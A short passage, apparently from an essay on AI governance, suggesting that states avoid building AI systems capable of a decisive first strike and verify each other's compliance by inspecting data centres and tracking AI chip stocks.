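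If such systems become possible, their owners could keep the peace by agreeing not to build anything that could win with a first strike. Each would need to verify that the others were complying, perhaps by inspecting data centres and tracking large stocks of AI chips. States could share that work instead of giving it to one authority, but they would still need the power to stop a developer that broke the agreement.
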